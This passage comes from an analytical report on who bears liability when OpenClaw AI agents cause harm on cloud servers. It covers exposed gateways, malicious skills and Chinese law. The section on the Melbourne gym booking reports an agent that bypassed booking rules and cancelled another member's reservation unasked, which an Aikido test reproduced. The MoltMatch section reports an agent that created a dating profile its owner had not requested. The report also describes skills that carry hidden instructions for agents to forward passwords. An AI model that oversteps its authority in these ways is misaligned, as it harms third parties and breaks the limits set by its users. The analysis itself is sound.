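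Some evidence suggests that users don't do their share. In a guide to securing OpenClaw on Lighthouse, Tencent Cloud says that most people buy a server, deploy the agent with one click, enter a model key and start using it. It says very few secure the server afterwards, but gives no figures. The company then asks readers to write firewall rules, generate a pair of login keys and edit a configuration file. A provider that knows its customers rarely secure their servers can't reasonably count on them as a second check.

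Dividing duties also lets each party blame another after an accident. In case A, the provider could point to the user's duty to check permissions. In case B, the cloud provider could blame the model, and the model provider could blame the lack of an approval step. The developers could reply that the user could have switched on an approval step, and the user could say that the request was lawful. The Alliance concedes that some organisations are unclear about where their responsibilities end, and that it can be hard to trace an agent's decisions and find the responsible party after an incident.

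One way to reduce this problem is to make a single party responsible for each task and treat anyone else's check as an extra safeguard. For example, the provider would be responsible for the state of the image when the server starts, even if the user was also supposed to check it.

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of the parties legally responsible for it. Suppose a court found the cloud provider 20% to blame for the tour company's loss and the user 80%. The company could collect all 100,000 from the provider, which would then have to recover 80,000 from the user. If the user had no money, the provider would bear the entire loss. This rule protects the victim, but it puts much of the burden back on the richest party, which supporters of divided duties wanted to avoid.

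Small suppliers could also struggle to meet the provider's 30 items, which the Alliance doesn't adjust for size beyond its general advice to choose suitable measures. Two people selling an image in a cloud marketplace would need an emergency support channel, repair deadlines, a support period for each version and instructions or a tool for removing the agent, just as Tencent would. OpenClaw began as a hobby project, and Steinberger could hardly have done all this alone.

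It would make more sense to assign duties according to what each supplier can afford. Anyone who publishes an image can close the gateway and state which version the image contains, but only larger suppliers could be expected to run an emergency support desk. Customers of small sellers would then get less help, and the sellers should tell them so before they buy.

### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

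The Chinese and Singaporean guidance consists of recommendations and doesn't entitle victims to compensation. It is separate from China's binding laws and from the national policy on agents that followed in May 2026. The tour company couldn't win a case merely by showing that a provider had ignored the Alliance's checklist.

A court could still use the guidance to decide whether a company was negligent. A published recommendation can help show that the industry knew about a danger and had a practical way to reduce it. In case A, the consumer's lawyer could produce CNCERT's alert about fragile defaults, its advice that cloud providers check and harden their servers, and the Alliance's instruction to restrict network access. If the defendant were Tencent Cloud, the lawyer could add that the company helped write that instruction.

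A provider's responsibility would depend partly on when the accident happened. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued an early warning about OpenClaw on 5 February, according to AI Safety in China, about a week after the first one-click offers. A provider that published an open gateway in January could say that it had no official guidance to follow, although closing unused ports was already a well-known precaution, but that excuse would not cover a provider still offering the same image in May.

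The provider's lawyer could also cite the guidance, because CNCERT had advised individuals to keep sensitive data away from OpenClaw and the consumer had uploaded tax records. A court might reduce the 8,000 for that reason, but it would probably ask whether the provider had passed the advice on. A company that advertises an agent for sorting documents also has a weak argument for blaming a customer who uploads them.

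Following the guidance wouldn't necessarily clear a provider. Companies that help write their own standards may set them too low, so a court could decide that a reasonable company would have done more. Departing from a recommendation wouldn't necessarily prove fault either, since the provider might have found a better precaution. Precise recommendations are more useful as evidence than vague ones, because a court can easily tell whether a provider kept logs for six months, but not whether it isolated an agent "according to actual needs".

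In case B, the guidance could make it harder for the tour company to recover anything. Suppose the provider had explained the risks, restricted the agent's access and required approval before it deleted files or transferred money, and the user had reviewed the permissions and installed every update. The agent could still have broken into the booking system without triggering an approval step. The provider and the user could then both cite the guidance as evidence that they had been careful, and the tour company might have to bear the whole loss of 100,000.

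## Who could have prevented the harms seen so far

Since January 2026, researchers have found tens of thousands of OpenClaw servers that strangers could reach, hundreds of malicious skills, and a few agents that went well beyond what their users asked. These failures make it possible to check who really had control. The evidence is better for the servers and skills, which outsiders can count, than for the agents' behavior, which is known mostly from users' own reports.

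### Servers open to the internet

OpenClaw's gateway normally listens for connections on port 18789 at the address 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. If someone changes the address to 0.0.0.0, the gateway listens on every network the machine is connected to. At home, the router usually still blocks connections from the internet. A rented server commonly has its own public address, so the firewall is the main remaining barrier. If the firewall allows traffic to that port, anyone on the internet can load the gateway's control panel.

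A guide on Alibaba Cloud's developer site shows how a user might expose the gateway. It describes 127.0.0.1 as the safest setting, but to fix the errors that appear when someone opens the control panel from another computer, it tells users to allow unencrypted logins, turn off the check on which device is connecting, and make the gateway listen on all addresses. The guide's title recommends using the firewall to limit who can connect, but none of the listed commands does so. Alibaba Cloud's security advice, *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now*, tells customers never to expose the port directly.

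Several companies have searched the internet for open gateways:

| Date in 2026 | Who searched | What they looked for | Copies found | Cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Control panels with either of two older names in the page title | 21,639 | At least 30% on Alibaba Cloud |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Page titles at first, then the panel's browser icon | 24,034, then 40,214 | 45% on Alibaba Cloud, 24.5% on DigitalOcean |
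| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys data | Responses typical of OpenClaw on port 18789 and three nearby ports | 63,070 | Tencent 14,000, Alibaba about 12,000, Baidu 5,400 |

Some of the increase was real, but the counts also depended on the search method. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes growth from about 1,000 copies to more than 21,000 in under a week. Censys searched for the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it would have missed any copy that already showed the name OpenClaw, which Steinberger had adopted the day before. SecurityScorecard's total rose by two thirds during a single investigation, partly because it switched from matching titles to matching icons. The 40,214 copies it found shared 28,663 internet addresses, and only 23,505 had an active control panel, according to Techzine.

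Later in February, SecurityScorecard reported 135,000 copies. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) calculates a 53% fall from that figure to the March count and attributes it to updates, firewall changes and safer settings. The fall may well be smaller, because the two figures come from different scanners and the March search covered only four ports. Alibaba Cloud says OpenClaw has used a random port by default since version 2026.2.9, so the March count could have missed newer servers that were fully exposed. This might also partly explain why Alibaba's share fell from 45% to 19%.

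Strangers can reach an exposed server, but they have not necessarily broken into it. Censys found that most of the panels still required a token. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, SecurityScorecard considered 12,812 copies open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. The magazine gives the share of vulnerable copies as 63%, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%, so these estimates are rough. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 copies to earlier breaches, but that doesn't show that the intruders came in through OpenClaw.

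CyberDesserts reports that on 31 March, 9,993 internet addresses were probing port 18789, which OpenClaw uses, and that the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs use the same port, so not all of the probes were aimed at OpenClaw. Nobody appears to have published a count of the servers that intruders entered.

For a server started from its own image, the cloud provider could have prevented the exposure by keeping the port closed, the easy fix that the least-cost argument relies on. On a bare server, the user had to set up an encrypted tunnel or a firewall rule, which is routine for an administrator but difficult for a beginner. Even then, the provider could have warned the user. Censys and SecurityScorecard found these servers from outside, without seeing any customer's files or messages. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DigitalOcean could have run the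 same search over their own addresses and emailed the affected customers. The privacy objection to monitoring agents has little force against this search, because anyone can run it.

The share of the exposure that came from providers' images is unknown. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that exposed copies were concentrated at large cloud and hosting companies, which suggested that people were reusing insecure set-ups at scale. Either a badly made image or a popular guide, like the one on Alibaba Cloud's developer site, would have that effect. DigitalOcean's share of the February scan comes to between 7,000 and 10,000, depending on whether the percentage refers to addresses or copies. Dividing this by the nearly 30,000 one-click servers its customers had created would not reliably give the proportion of those servers that were exposed, because some of the exposed copies may have been on bare servers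 where the customer had installed OpenClaw by hand.

### Default settings and the January patches

SecurityScorecard blamed the developers for the exposure. Techzine repeats the company's claim that OpenClaw listens on 0.0.0.0 (all network addresses) by default, which contradicts the developers' documentation. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a third-party review of the code, largely resolves the contradiction. A normal installation of the early February version listens only on the internal address. The developers' setup for Docker, which runs programs in containers, listens on all addresses because the container needs this to communicate with the outside. Both descriptions of the default are therefore correct for some users.

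The review also found that the gateway refuses to start on an outside address unless the user has set a token or password. The developers tightened this check on 26 January. Alibaba Cloud confirms that early versions did not enforce a token on some connections. The review's claim that commands need human confirmation by default is weaker, since the developers' documentation describes the opposite for a single user.

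The flaw CVE-2026-25253 left a gateway vulnerable even when a token protected it. A single click by the user could send the token to an attacker, who could then run commands on the machine. The developers fixed this flaw in version 2026.1.29 and four others in versions numbered between 2026.1.20 and 2026.1.30. All five fixes were already available when SecurityScorecard published its findings on 9 February.

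Many servers didn't have the fixes. In SecurityScorecard's scan, 78% of the exposed copies still showed the names Clawdbot or Moltbot, so they probably predated them.

The cloud providers' images compare with the original software as follows:

| Installation | Access to the gateway at the start | Fix for CVE-2026-25253 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' normal installation | Same machine only | From version 2026.1.29 |
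| Developers' Docker set-up | All network addresses | From version 2026.1.29 |
| DigitalOcean | Behind a firewall | Unclear for the first image, published on 29 January |
| Tencent Cloud | Control panel blocked from the public address | Present if template 2026.1.29 contains the version of that number |
| Alibaba Cloud | Random port and token | Date not published |
| AWS Lightsail | Access token, changed daily from version 2026.3.2 | Present in version 2026.2.17 |
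| Huawei Cloud | Port closed | Present in version 2026.1.30 |

Most of these images were configured at least as cautiously as the original software, and AWS released its image late enough to avoid the flaw. None of the providers seems to have published the date it patched its image, so it is harder to establish how quickly each one acted. A version number shows that an image had the fix by a certain point, but not how many customers had already started an older image and had to install the fix themselves.

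Providers also chose to offer the software very early. In The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), published about a week after the first cloud offers, Steinberger says of OpenClaw and its security, "It's simply not done yet". A cloud company that waited a month would have lost some customers, but it would have kept the January flaws out of its software image.

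### Malicious skills

An attacker doesn't need an open port to get a malicious skill onto a machine, because the user installs it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a skill has all the agent's powers. Once installed, the skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to. Some skills on ClawHub delivered Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Mac computers. Others asked the user to paste a command, supposedly to repair the set-up.

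Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports the best-known audit. Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov worked with an OpenClaw agent called Alex, which introduces itself at the start of the article. Other teams have since reached very different totals:

| Audit | Skills examined | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 malicious | About 7.7% |
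| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 from ClawHub and a second store | Critical security flaw | 13% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Oathe | 1,620, chosen at random | 88 dangerous or malicious | 5.4% |
| Koi's scanner, on Oathe's sample | 1,620 | 7 malicious | 0.4% |

The auditors were partly counting different things. Snyk's *ToxicSkills* (2026) covers critical flaws, which a careless author can create without meaning harm. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, uses the stricter label "likely malicious". Unit 42 also cites the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks.

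The last two rows are the most revealing because they describe the same skills. In Oathe's *We audited 1620 AI agent skills*, Oathe's scanner flagged 88 skills and Koi's flagged seven. Oathe sells its scanner, so it had a reason to show that a competitor had missed things, but it also admitted to a false positive and three flaws in its method. At Koi's 7.7% share, Koi's scanner would have flagged about 125 skills in this sample. It may have flagged only seven because ClawHub had already removed many of the skills on Koi's list.

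None of these figures measures harm, because 800 malicious skills that hardly anyone installed could do less harm than a single one that emptied thousands of accounts. The audits would be much more useful if they reported how many times each malicious skill was installed and included some record of victims.

The store's operator is in the best position to prevent these harms, because one scan before publication protects everyone who might install the skill. In early February ClawHub let anybody publish, and Alibaba Cloud's advice still describes it as having no identity checks or code review. According to OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report*, after the audits the developers added a way to report skills and automatic scanning by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware, but it is less likely to flag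 a text file containing plain-English instructions for the agent to forward the user's passwords.

Koi's first audit suggests that a basic check was feasible, since a researcher and an agent could cover the whole store. Someone would also have had to handle appeals from wrongly flagged authors. In February this work would have fallen to Steinberger and a group of volunteers. The cloud companies had more money and staff, and could have shipped their images with installation from ClawHub switched off until the store had some vetting. Alibaba Cloud chose to scan skills on the server before they run. Tencent copied the store on 11 March, more than three weeks after Koi had published its second count, so it had ample warning to check what it was copying.

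The one easy precaution for users is to stick to the skills that come with OpenClaw. Alibaba Cloud also tells them to check the code of any other skill by hand. Someone who needed one-click deployment probably can't do that, and even the professional scanners flagged different skills as dangerous.

### The gym booking in Melbourne

Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells document-processing AI, used OpenClaw with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to manage his email and calendar. In April 2026 he asked it to book his gym's classes, which filled up quickly. The agent found that it could send requests directly to the booking software and reserve places months ahead, although the gym's rules didn't allow this.

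Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It replied that the software had no check to stop one member from cancelling another's reservation. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", it wrote, adding that the cancellation had gone through and Bird was now third. When he asked it to undo this, it said it couldn't add the person back. It then wrote to the software company about the flaw, on his instructions.

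The case became widely known only on 10 August, when ABC News in Australia reported it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes it as Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. Much of the story still depends on the accounts of Bird and his agent. Bird's article, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, says the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but doesn't say that it did. The claim that it removed someone comes from the agent's messages, which ABC published. Bird later deleted the article and declined to speak to the BBC, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which republished the BBC's report.

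Neither Anthropic nor the booking-software company answered reporters' questions, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The gym-goer who lost a place hasn't come forward. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* mentions readers who distrusted the story because Bird sells AI products. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists everyone involved as "alleged". The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, issued advice the day after ABC's report, but the advice relied on that report without independently confirming the facts (ASD, 2026).

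A later experiment showed that an agent like Bird's can behave as he described, which makes his story more believable but doesn't prove it. The security company Aikido built an imitation gym website with the two weaknesses Bird had described and ran the same model through an April version of OpenClaw. The agent got around the limit on advance bookings in nine of ten conversations, five times after the user's first message. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that it also cancelled another member's reservation in two conversations, although nobody had told it to exploit a flaw. Aikido tested only one version on one artificial site, with the model's extended reasoning turned off, and expected that more reasoning would produce more refusals.

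If the account is true, the company that wrote the booking software had the simplest way to prevent the cancellation. Its server should have checked that a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked the lack of such a check first in its 2023 list of risks for this kind of software. Adding the check is usually a small job, and it would also have stopped a human from cancelling someone else's reservation.

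Anthropic could also have helped prevent the harm. Before releasing Opus 4.6 in February, it warned that the model was sometimes "overly agentic" and took risky actions without asking permission. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse to behave this way, and that the same thing could happen with any harness. He is probably right about harnesses, but his project could still have required approval before an agent changed another person's booking.

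Bird's share of the responsibility depends on the request. Engadget's writer wondered how Bird could have been more careful when all he did was ask for a gym class, and that seems right for the first request. But by the time he asked about the waiting list, he knew that the agent had already got around the gym's rules. He could have told it to use only the ordinary booking page, or to ask before doing anything that affected other members. Either instruction would have taken only a sentence, though a model that ignores restrictions might not have followed it.

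It isn't clear whether the agent was running on a rented server. If it was, the cloud provider could have done little, because the requests went to a website the user had asked the agent to use. A strict sandbox like the one in AWS's image might have prevented the cancellation, but only because it would probably have prevented the booking too. This is close to case B, except that the harm was a lost place in a pilates class rather than a loss of 100,000.

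### The MoltMatch profile

MoltMatch is an experimental dating site where AI agents create profiles and talk to one another on their owners' behalf. In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, told reporters that he had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and join platforms for agents, such as the social network Moltbook. He later discovered that it had created a MoltMatch profile for him and was screening possible partners. Luo said he had not explicitly told it to do this and that the profile didn't reflect who he was.

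The profile's existence is easier to establish than Luo's instructions to the agent, which are known only from his own account. He says he had invited the agent to explore such platforms, so joining one was within a broad reading of his request, but describing him to potential partners went further than most people would expect.

The news agency AFP also examined prominent MoltMatch profiles and found at least one that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. She was entirely a third party, with no agent and no account. Either an agent or its owner could have chosen the photographs.

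MoltMatch could have prevented Luo's problem by asking him to confirm the profile before publishing it, as many websites do with a new email address. That would not have protected the model whose photographs appeared in a false profile, because the profile's owner could have confirmed it. To protect her, MoltMatch would have had to check that the photographs showed the account's owner, which is more expensive and intrusive. Luo could have given narrower instructions, and OpenClaw could have asked him before opening an account in his name. A cloud provider would have had no practical way to tell that a new dating profile was unwelcome.

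### What changed by late 2026

Some defaults improved. Alibaba Cloud writes that since version 2026.3.2, new installations start with a restricted set of messaging tools that excludes the high-risk ones. Alibaba Cloud also lets customers of its simpler servers shut off public access with one click. The chip company Nvidia announced NemoClaw, a security layer that runs the agent in a sandbox and controls which outside services it can contact.

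Version 2.0 still left the sandbox off by default. Brandon Vigliarolo, who reviewed it for The Register, criticised this and found that OpenClaw still stored passwords and keys unencrypted. The new shared sessions had no firm network or file-system barriers. He concluded that the developers were bringing the agent to more people without making it secure by default. Cloud providers can still offer a safer version by switching the sandbox on in their own images, as AWS did months earlier.

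We can't yet say whether an agent is safer in the cloud or at home, because a fair comparison would need the number of agents running in each place and the number of incidents among them, and neither figure is available. The scans can't provide these figures because home routers hide most machines from them. Censys warned that its breakdown by provider probably reflected what it could see. A hidden agent can still be dangerous, since closing the port doesn't stop a malicious skill, and a family computer may hold far more private data than a new server. People don't always keep the agent separate in the cloud either, as CyberDesserts found databases running beside OpenClaw on thousands of exposed machines.

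There is also no public count comparing servers started from a provider's image with those that users set up by hand, though cloud providers could produce one from their own records. It would show whether one-click deployment has made beginners safer or has mainly put more of them online.

| Failure | What would have prevented it | Who could have done it | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open gateway in a provider's image | A closed port | Cloud provider | One setting and a test before each release |
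| Open gateway on a bare server | A tunnel or firewall rule | User; the provider could search its network and send warnings | About an hour for a beginner; regular scans for the provider |
| Known flaw on a running server | An update | User, or the provider if it manages the agent | One command on some platforms, reinstallation on others |
| Malicious skill | Checks before publication | OpenClaw's developers for ClawHub; Tencent for its copy | Automatic scans, plus staff to handle mistakes |
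| Cancelled gym place | A check on who owns the reservation | Booking-software company; the model provider, OpenClaw's developers and the user could have reduced the risk | Usually a small change to the code |
| Unwanted dating profile | Confirmation by the person described | MoltMatch, or OpenClaw's developers through an approval step | One message for each new profile |

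## How Chinese law assigns liability

China has no statute on who pays when an AI agent causes harm. An injured person must rely mainly on the Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2021. Under the Code, a cloud provider that makes its own mistake, such as leaving a gateway open, has a much weaker defense than one whose customer misuses a sound server.

### The fault rule and network services

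Under the general rule in Article 1165, anyone who through fault infringes another person's civil rights or interests and causes damage must compensate that person. The injured person normally has to prove the fault. Article 1166 allows liability without fault only where a statute provides for it, and no statute does so for AI agents as such.

Articles 1194 to 1197 adapt the general rule to the internet:

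| Article | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1194 | Users and network service providers are liable for the wrongs they themselves commit online | A provider hides a back door in its image |
| 1195 | After a valid notice of a user's wrong, the provider must forward it to the user and take necessary measures; if it fails to act in time, it shares liability for the additional harm | The tour company reports a server that keeps attacking its booking page |
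| 1196 | The user may reply with evidence; the provider then lifts the measures unless the complainant goes to court or the authorities within a reasonable time | The customer shows that they had permission to test the system |
| 1197 | A provider that knew or should have known of a user's wrong and took no necessary measures shares liability with the user | Staff notice that a customer is using servers to steal passwords and do nothing |

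The "should have known" standard is newer. In China Daily's English version, the Tort Liability Law of 2010, which the Code replaced, applied when a provider was "aware" of the wrong.

The timing of a notice can greatly affect how much a cloud provider is liable for. Suppose the agent in case B kept returning to the booking system and had cost the tour company 70,000 by the time the company sent the provider a valid notice. The provider ignored it, and the company lost another 30,000. Under Article 1195, the provider would share liability for only the 30,000. If it should have known about the attack from the start, Article 1197 could make it share liability for the whole 100,000.

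Under both articles, a provider's liability for a user's wrongdoing depends on whether the provider should have stopped it. The articles are the Chinese version of the hosting exemption, and they don't excuse a provider's own carelessness.

### Locojoy v. Alibaba Cloud

Locojoy, a Beijing games company, made a mobile game called *I Am MT Online*. In August 2015, players told it that a website was offering a pirated version and selling credit for it. Locojoy couldn't find out who ran the site, but it traced the game to a server at Alibaba Cloud. In October it sent Alibaba Cloud three notices, asking it to delete the game and identify the customer. Alibaba Cloud did not delete the game, and Locojoy sued.

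*云服务商的侵权责任认定探析*, an analysis by the law firm Guantao, describes the case in both courts. The Shijingshan District Court in Beijing accepted that a company renting out servers need not check in advance what customers store on them. But it held that once Alibaba Cloud knew of the complaint, it should have taken reasonable steps to stop Locojoy's losses from growing. The court awarded Locojoy 250,000 yuan in damages and 11,240 yuan in costs.

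In 2019 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court reversed this decision and dismissed all of Locojoy's claims. It found all three notices invalid. Locojoy had sent the first through Alibaba Cloud's technical support channel instead of its complaints channel. The other two lacked the information a provider needs to identify the rights holder, find the material and judge the complaint.

The appeal court also accepted that forwarding a valid notice to the customer could be enough for Alibaba Cloud, because a company that rents out servers can't simply delete one file from a customer's machine. It would have to shut down or wipe the server, and a national standard bars it from looking at customers' data without permission. Guantao adds that the pirates had already agreed to pay Locojoy 4 million yuan during a criminal case against them.

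This ruling gives a strong defence to a company that rents out a bare server. Guantao stresses that Alibaba Cloud supplied only infrastructure, and that a provider has more control when it also supplies the platform or the finished application. An OpenClaw image falls between a bare server and a finished application.

The ruling helps the provider much less in case A. Nobody has to notify a company about what is in its own image, and the company can check it without breaching any customer's privacy. Even where a customer's agent is attacking someone, the argument against shutting down a server is weaker than it was in 2019, because pausing a small server that runs one person's agent mainly affects that person. Guantao's concern was that other customers' services might stop too. Tencent Cloud's plugin agreement already allows it to suspend a customer.

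### WeChat's mini-programs

Tencent won a similar case over mini-programs, small apps that open inside its messaging app WeChat. According to Yiu's *ISP Liability*, Daodou, a company that held the exclusive online rights to a series of psychology tutorials, found copies in three mini-programs run by another company, Baizan. Daodou asked Tencent to disconnect them. Tencent replied that it had no legal duty to do so and faced technical obstacles.

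On 27 February 2019, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that Tencent was not liable to Daodou. The tutorials were on the developer's servers, which Tencent could not access to examine or delete anything. Tencent also charged for technical services regardless of what the mini-programs contained. The court compared Tencent to a network access provider and concluded that the duty to remove material after a notice did not apply to such basic services. It added that providers of these services still had duties under the Cybersecurity Law to act against gambling, pornography and terrorism. Hangzhou's intermediate court upheld the result.

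A company that built and promoted an OpenClaw image could rely on little of this reasoning, because it selected the software and runs the agent on its own servers. Tencent, by contrast, had promoted mini-programs in general, and Baizan had put the tutorials in these three. The comparison with network access would help the company more if a user's agent did something harmful that the company could neither see nor predict.

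Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, the necessary measures after a notice depend on the type of service, which allows for providers that can do very little. Even those providers must still forward the notice, so the idea that some have no duty at all is also hard to reconcile with the Code.

### Ultraman and Medusa

The Hangzhou courts were stricter with a platform that had itself promoted the material. Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology ran a site where users could train and share LoRA models, small add-ons that make an image generator draw a particular character or style. Some users had trained add-ons on Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The platform displayed them on its home page under "Recommendations" and "IP Works", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

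The company that held the Chinese rights to Ultraman asked for 300,000 yuan. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* records the platform's reply that it was a neutral tool, that users had uploaded all the Ultraman pictures, and that it had a takedown procedure. On 25 September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court ordered the platform to stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan for helping users infringe. The intermediate court upheld the judgment on 30 December.

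Hogan Lovells explains why the court thought the platform should have known about the infringement. The platform had adapted open-source models for paying users and earned money from memberships and credits. Ultraman is famous, so the infringement was obvious to anyone who looked at the home page. The result was also easy to foresee because a LoRA model reliably produces the same character. Yet the platform's terms said it would not review uploads, its complaint channel was hard to find, and it began blocking Ultraman material only after the lawsuit.

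Much of this also describes a cloud company that packages OpenClaw, advertises it and disclaims responsibility in its terms. The main difference is that some of the harm is harder to foresee. An engineer testing a software image can recognise an open gateway as easily as a visitor recognises Ultraman, but would have no reason to expect one customer's agent to break into a boat company's booking system.

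A Shanghai court reached the opposite result in November 2025 in a case about Medusa, a character from the fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The court ordered the user who had trained the LoRA model to pay 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that the court cleared the platform because it had a complaint system, its user agreement protected intellectual property, and nothing showed that it was at fault. A cloud provider can therefore improve its legal position by answering complaints promptly and not advertising dangerous uses.

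These are all copyright cases, and Chinese courts are not generally bound by one another's decisions. Articles 1195 and 1197 cover other civil rights too, so a judge could apply the same reasoning to a case about a hacked server. But the judge would have to decide what checks a careful cloud company would make, and copyright decisions give little guidance on that.

### Is an agent a product?

Under product liability, the consumer in case A would not have to prove carelessness. Article 1202 of the Civil Code makes a producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. Article 1203 lets the injured person claim from either the producer or the seller, who can then settle the matter between themselves. If a company discovers the defect after release, Article 1206 requires it to stop selling the product, warn people or recall it. For OpenClaw, the obvious equivalents would be an emailed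 warning and a corrected image.

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to software. The Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale. Lawyers who would include software point out that a cloud image is a standard item that thousands of people receive in identical form, and that customers can't inspect it, just as they can't inspect the inside of a kettle. Software built into a car can already make the car defective. The arguments against including software are that an image is not a physical object, that OpenClaw's developers don't sell it, and that a managed agent such as DuClaw looks more like a service. A cloud company would find it harder than the developers to argue that nothing was for sale, since it uses the free software to rent out servers.

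The Hangzhou Internet Court treated a chatbot as a service in a decision that became public in January 2026. The chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The user sued the company behind it. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, applied the ordinary fault rule instead of product liability, and dismissed the claim. It reasoned partly that generated text is not usually dangerous in itself. That is less true of an agent that can run commands and delete files, so the ruling doesn't settle the question for OpenClaw.

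Even if OpenClaw were a product, the Product Quality Law would leave gaps. A producer can avoid liability by proving that the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation. In case A, that defence would protect OpenClaw's developers but not the provider that opened the gateway. A producer can also avoid liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. This second defence would not cover an open port. A model provider might try it in case B, although companies already know that agents sometimes take reckless steps.

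### Duties that regulators enforce

Cloud providers also have duties to the state. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that the generative AI measures of August 2023 apply to companies whose services generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and an official filing. Providers must deal with illegal content and track the sources of their training data.

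DuClaw probably falls under these measures, because Baidu offers the public a finished agent with models attached. A bare server almost certainly does not. The status of an image with a preselected model is less clear, and the filing duty may fall on the model's own provider. The measures mostly concern content and data, so a cloud provider could follow them all and still publish an image with an open gateway.

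The Cybersecurity Law applies more directly. It requires companies that run networks to protect them, and suppliers of network products and services to fix security flaws promptly, tell users and report to the authorities. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan and added a general article on AI, which provides for research support and closer supervision of risks. Under the Cybersecurity Law, those who harm others by violating it bear civil liability "in accordance with law". The consumer in case A could use a violation as evidence of fault, but would still have to bring the claim under the Civil Code.

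Rules on software vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, require a supplier that learns of a flaw in its product to report it to the industry ministry within two days and organise a repair. Companies that run networks must fix flaws in their own systems. The rules are hard to apply neatly to OpenClaw because the foundation writes the code abroad while cloud companies in China package it. A Chinese provider that builds an image would struggle to argue that it supplies no product, but it may have to wait for the developers to fix a flaw.

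A cloud company can get into trouble with the Chinese authorities over open-source code it didn't write. In late 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software all over the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly.

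In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including agents, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The reasons included missing filings and weak safety controls. Fines and removals may deter careless companies, but they don't compensate the people harmed.

### The May 2026 Opinions on agents

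On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions, China's first national policy specifically on AI agents. In the Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control among the dangers of agents. The official also cited the government's target of more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027.

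Several of the points concern responsibility, in the translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*:

- **Authority (point 6).** Companies should distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say, and agents must not exceed what users have authorised.
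- **Supply chain (point 9).** The ministries want security standards for an agent's whole life, and stronger controls over its access to models and its use of add-on tools.
- **Levels of risk (point 11).** In sensitive sectors, regulators may require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday office work and entertainment, they will rely on companies' own checks, reporting and the rules of distribution platforms.
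- **Contracts (point 13).** Distribution platforms and service providers should write fair terms that make each side's rights and responsibilities clear.
- **Reputation (point 14).** Industry bodies should set up voluntary credit ratings that penalise, among other things, hiding information about defects.

Most private use of OpenClaw would fall into the lighter category in point 11. Point 6 describes case B well, since the user authorised a booking and not a break-in. But the ministries do not say who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. Users' "final say" could count against them if a court decided that they should have stopped the agent, which is unrealistic when it acts within seconds and without a confirmation prompt.

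The tour company could not sue anyone under the Opinions, because they contain no clause on compensation, and much of their language is about encouraging, guiding and exploring. China's Legislation Law also reserves the basic rules of civil law for statutes, so three government departments could not have created a new right to damages by issuing the Opinions. In China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui describes the Opinions as a supporting document for the government's wider AI plan, aimed at public bodies, state companies and large platforms.

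A judge could still use them, like the emergency centre's guidelines and the industry guide, as background when deciding what a careful company does. Point 13 might help a consumer argue that a contract putting every risk on the user is unfair, but it is vague, and the Civil Code has firmer rules on unfair terms.

### Limits for officials, subsidies for businesses

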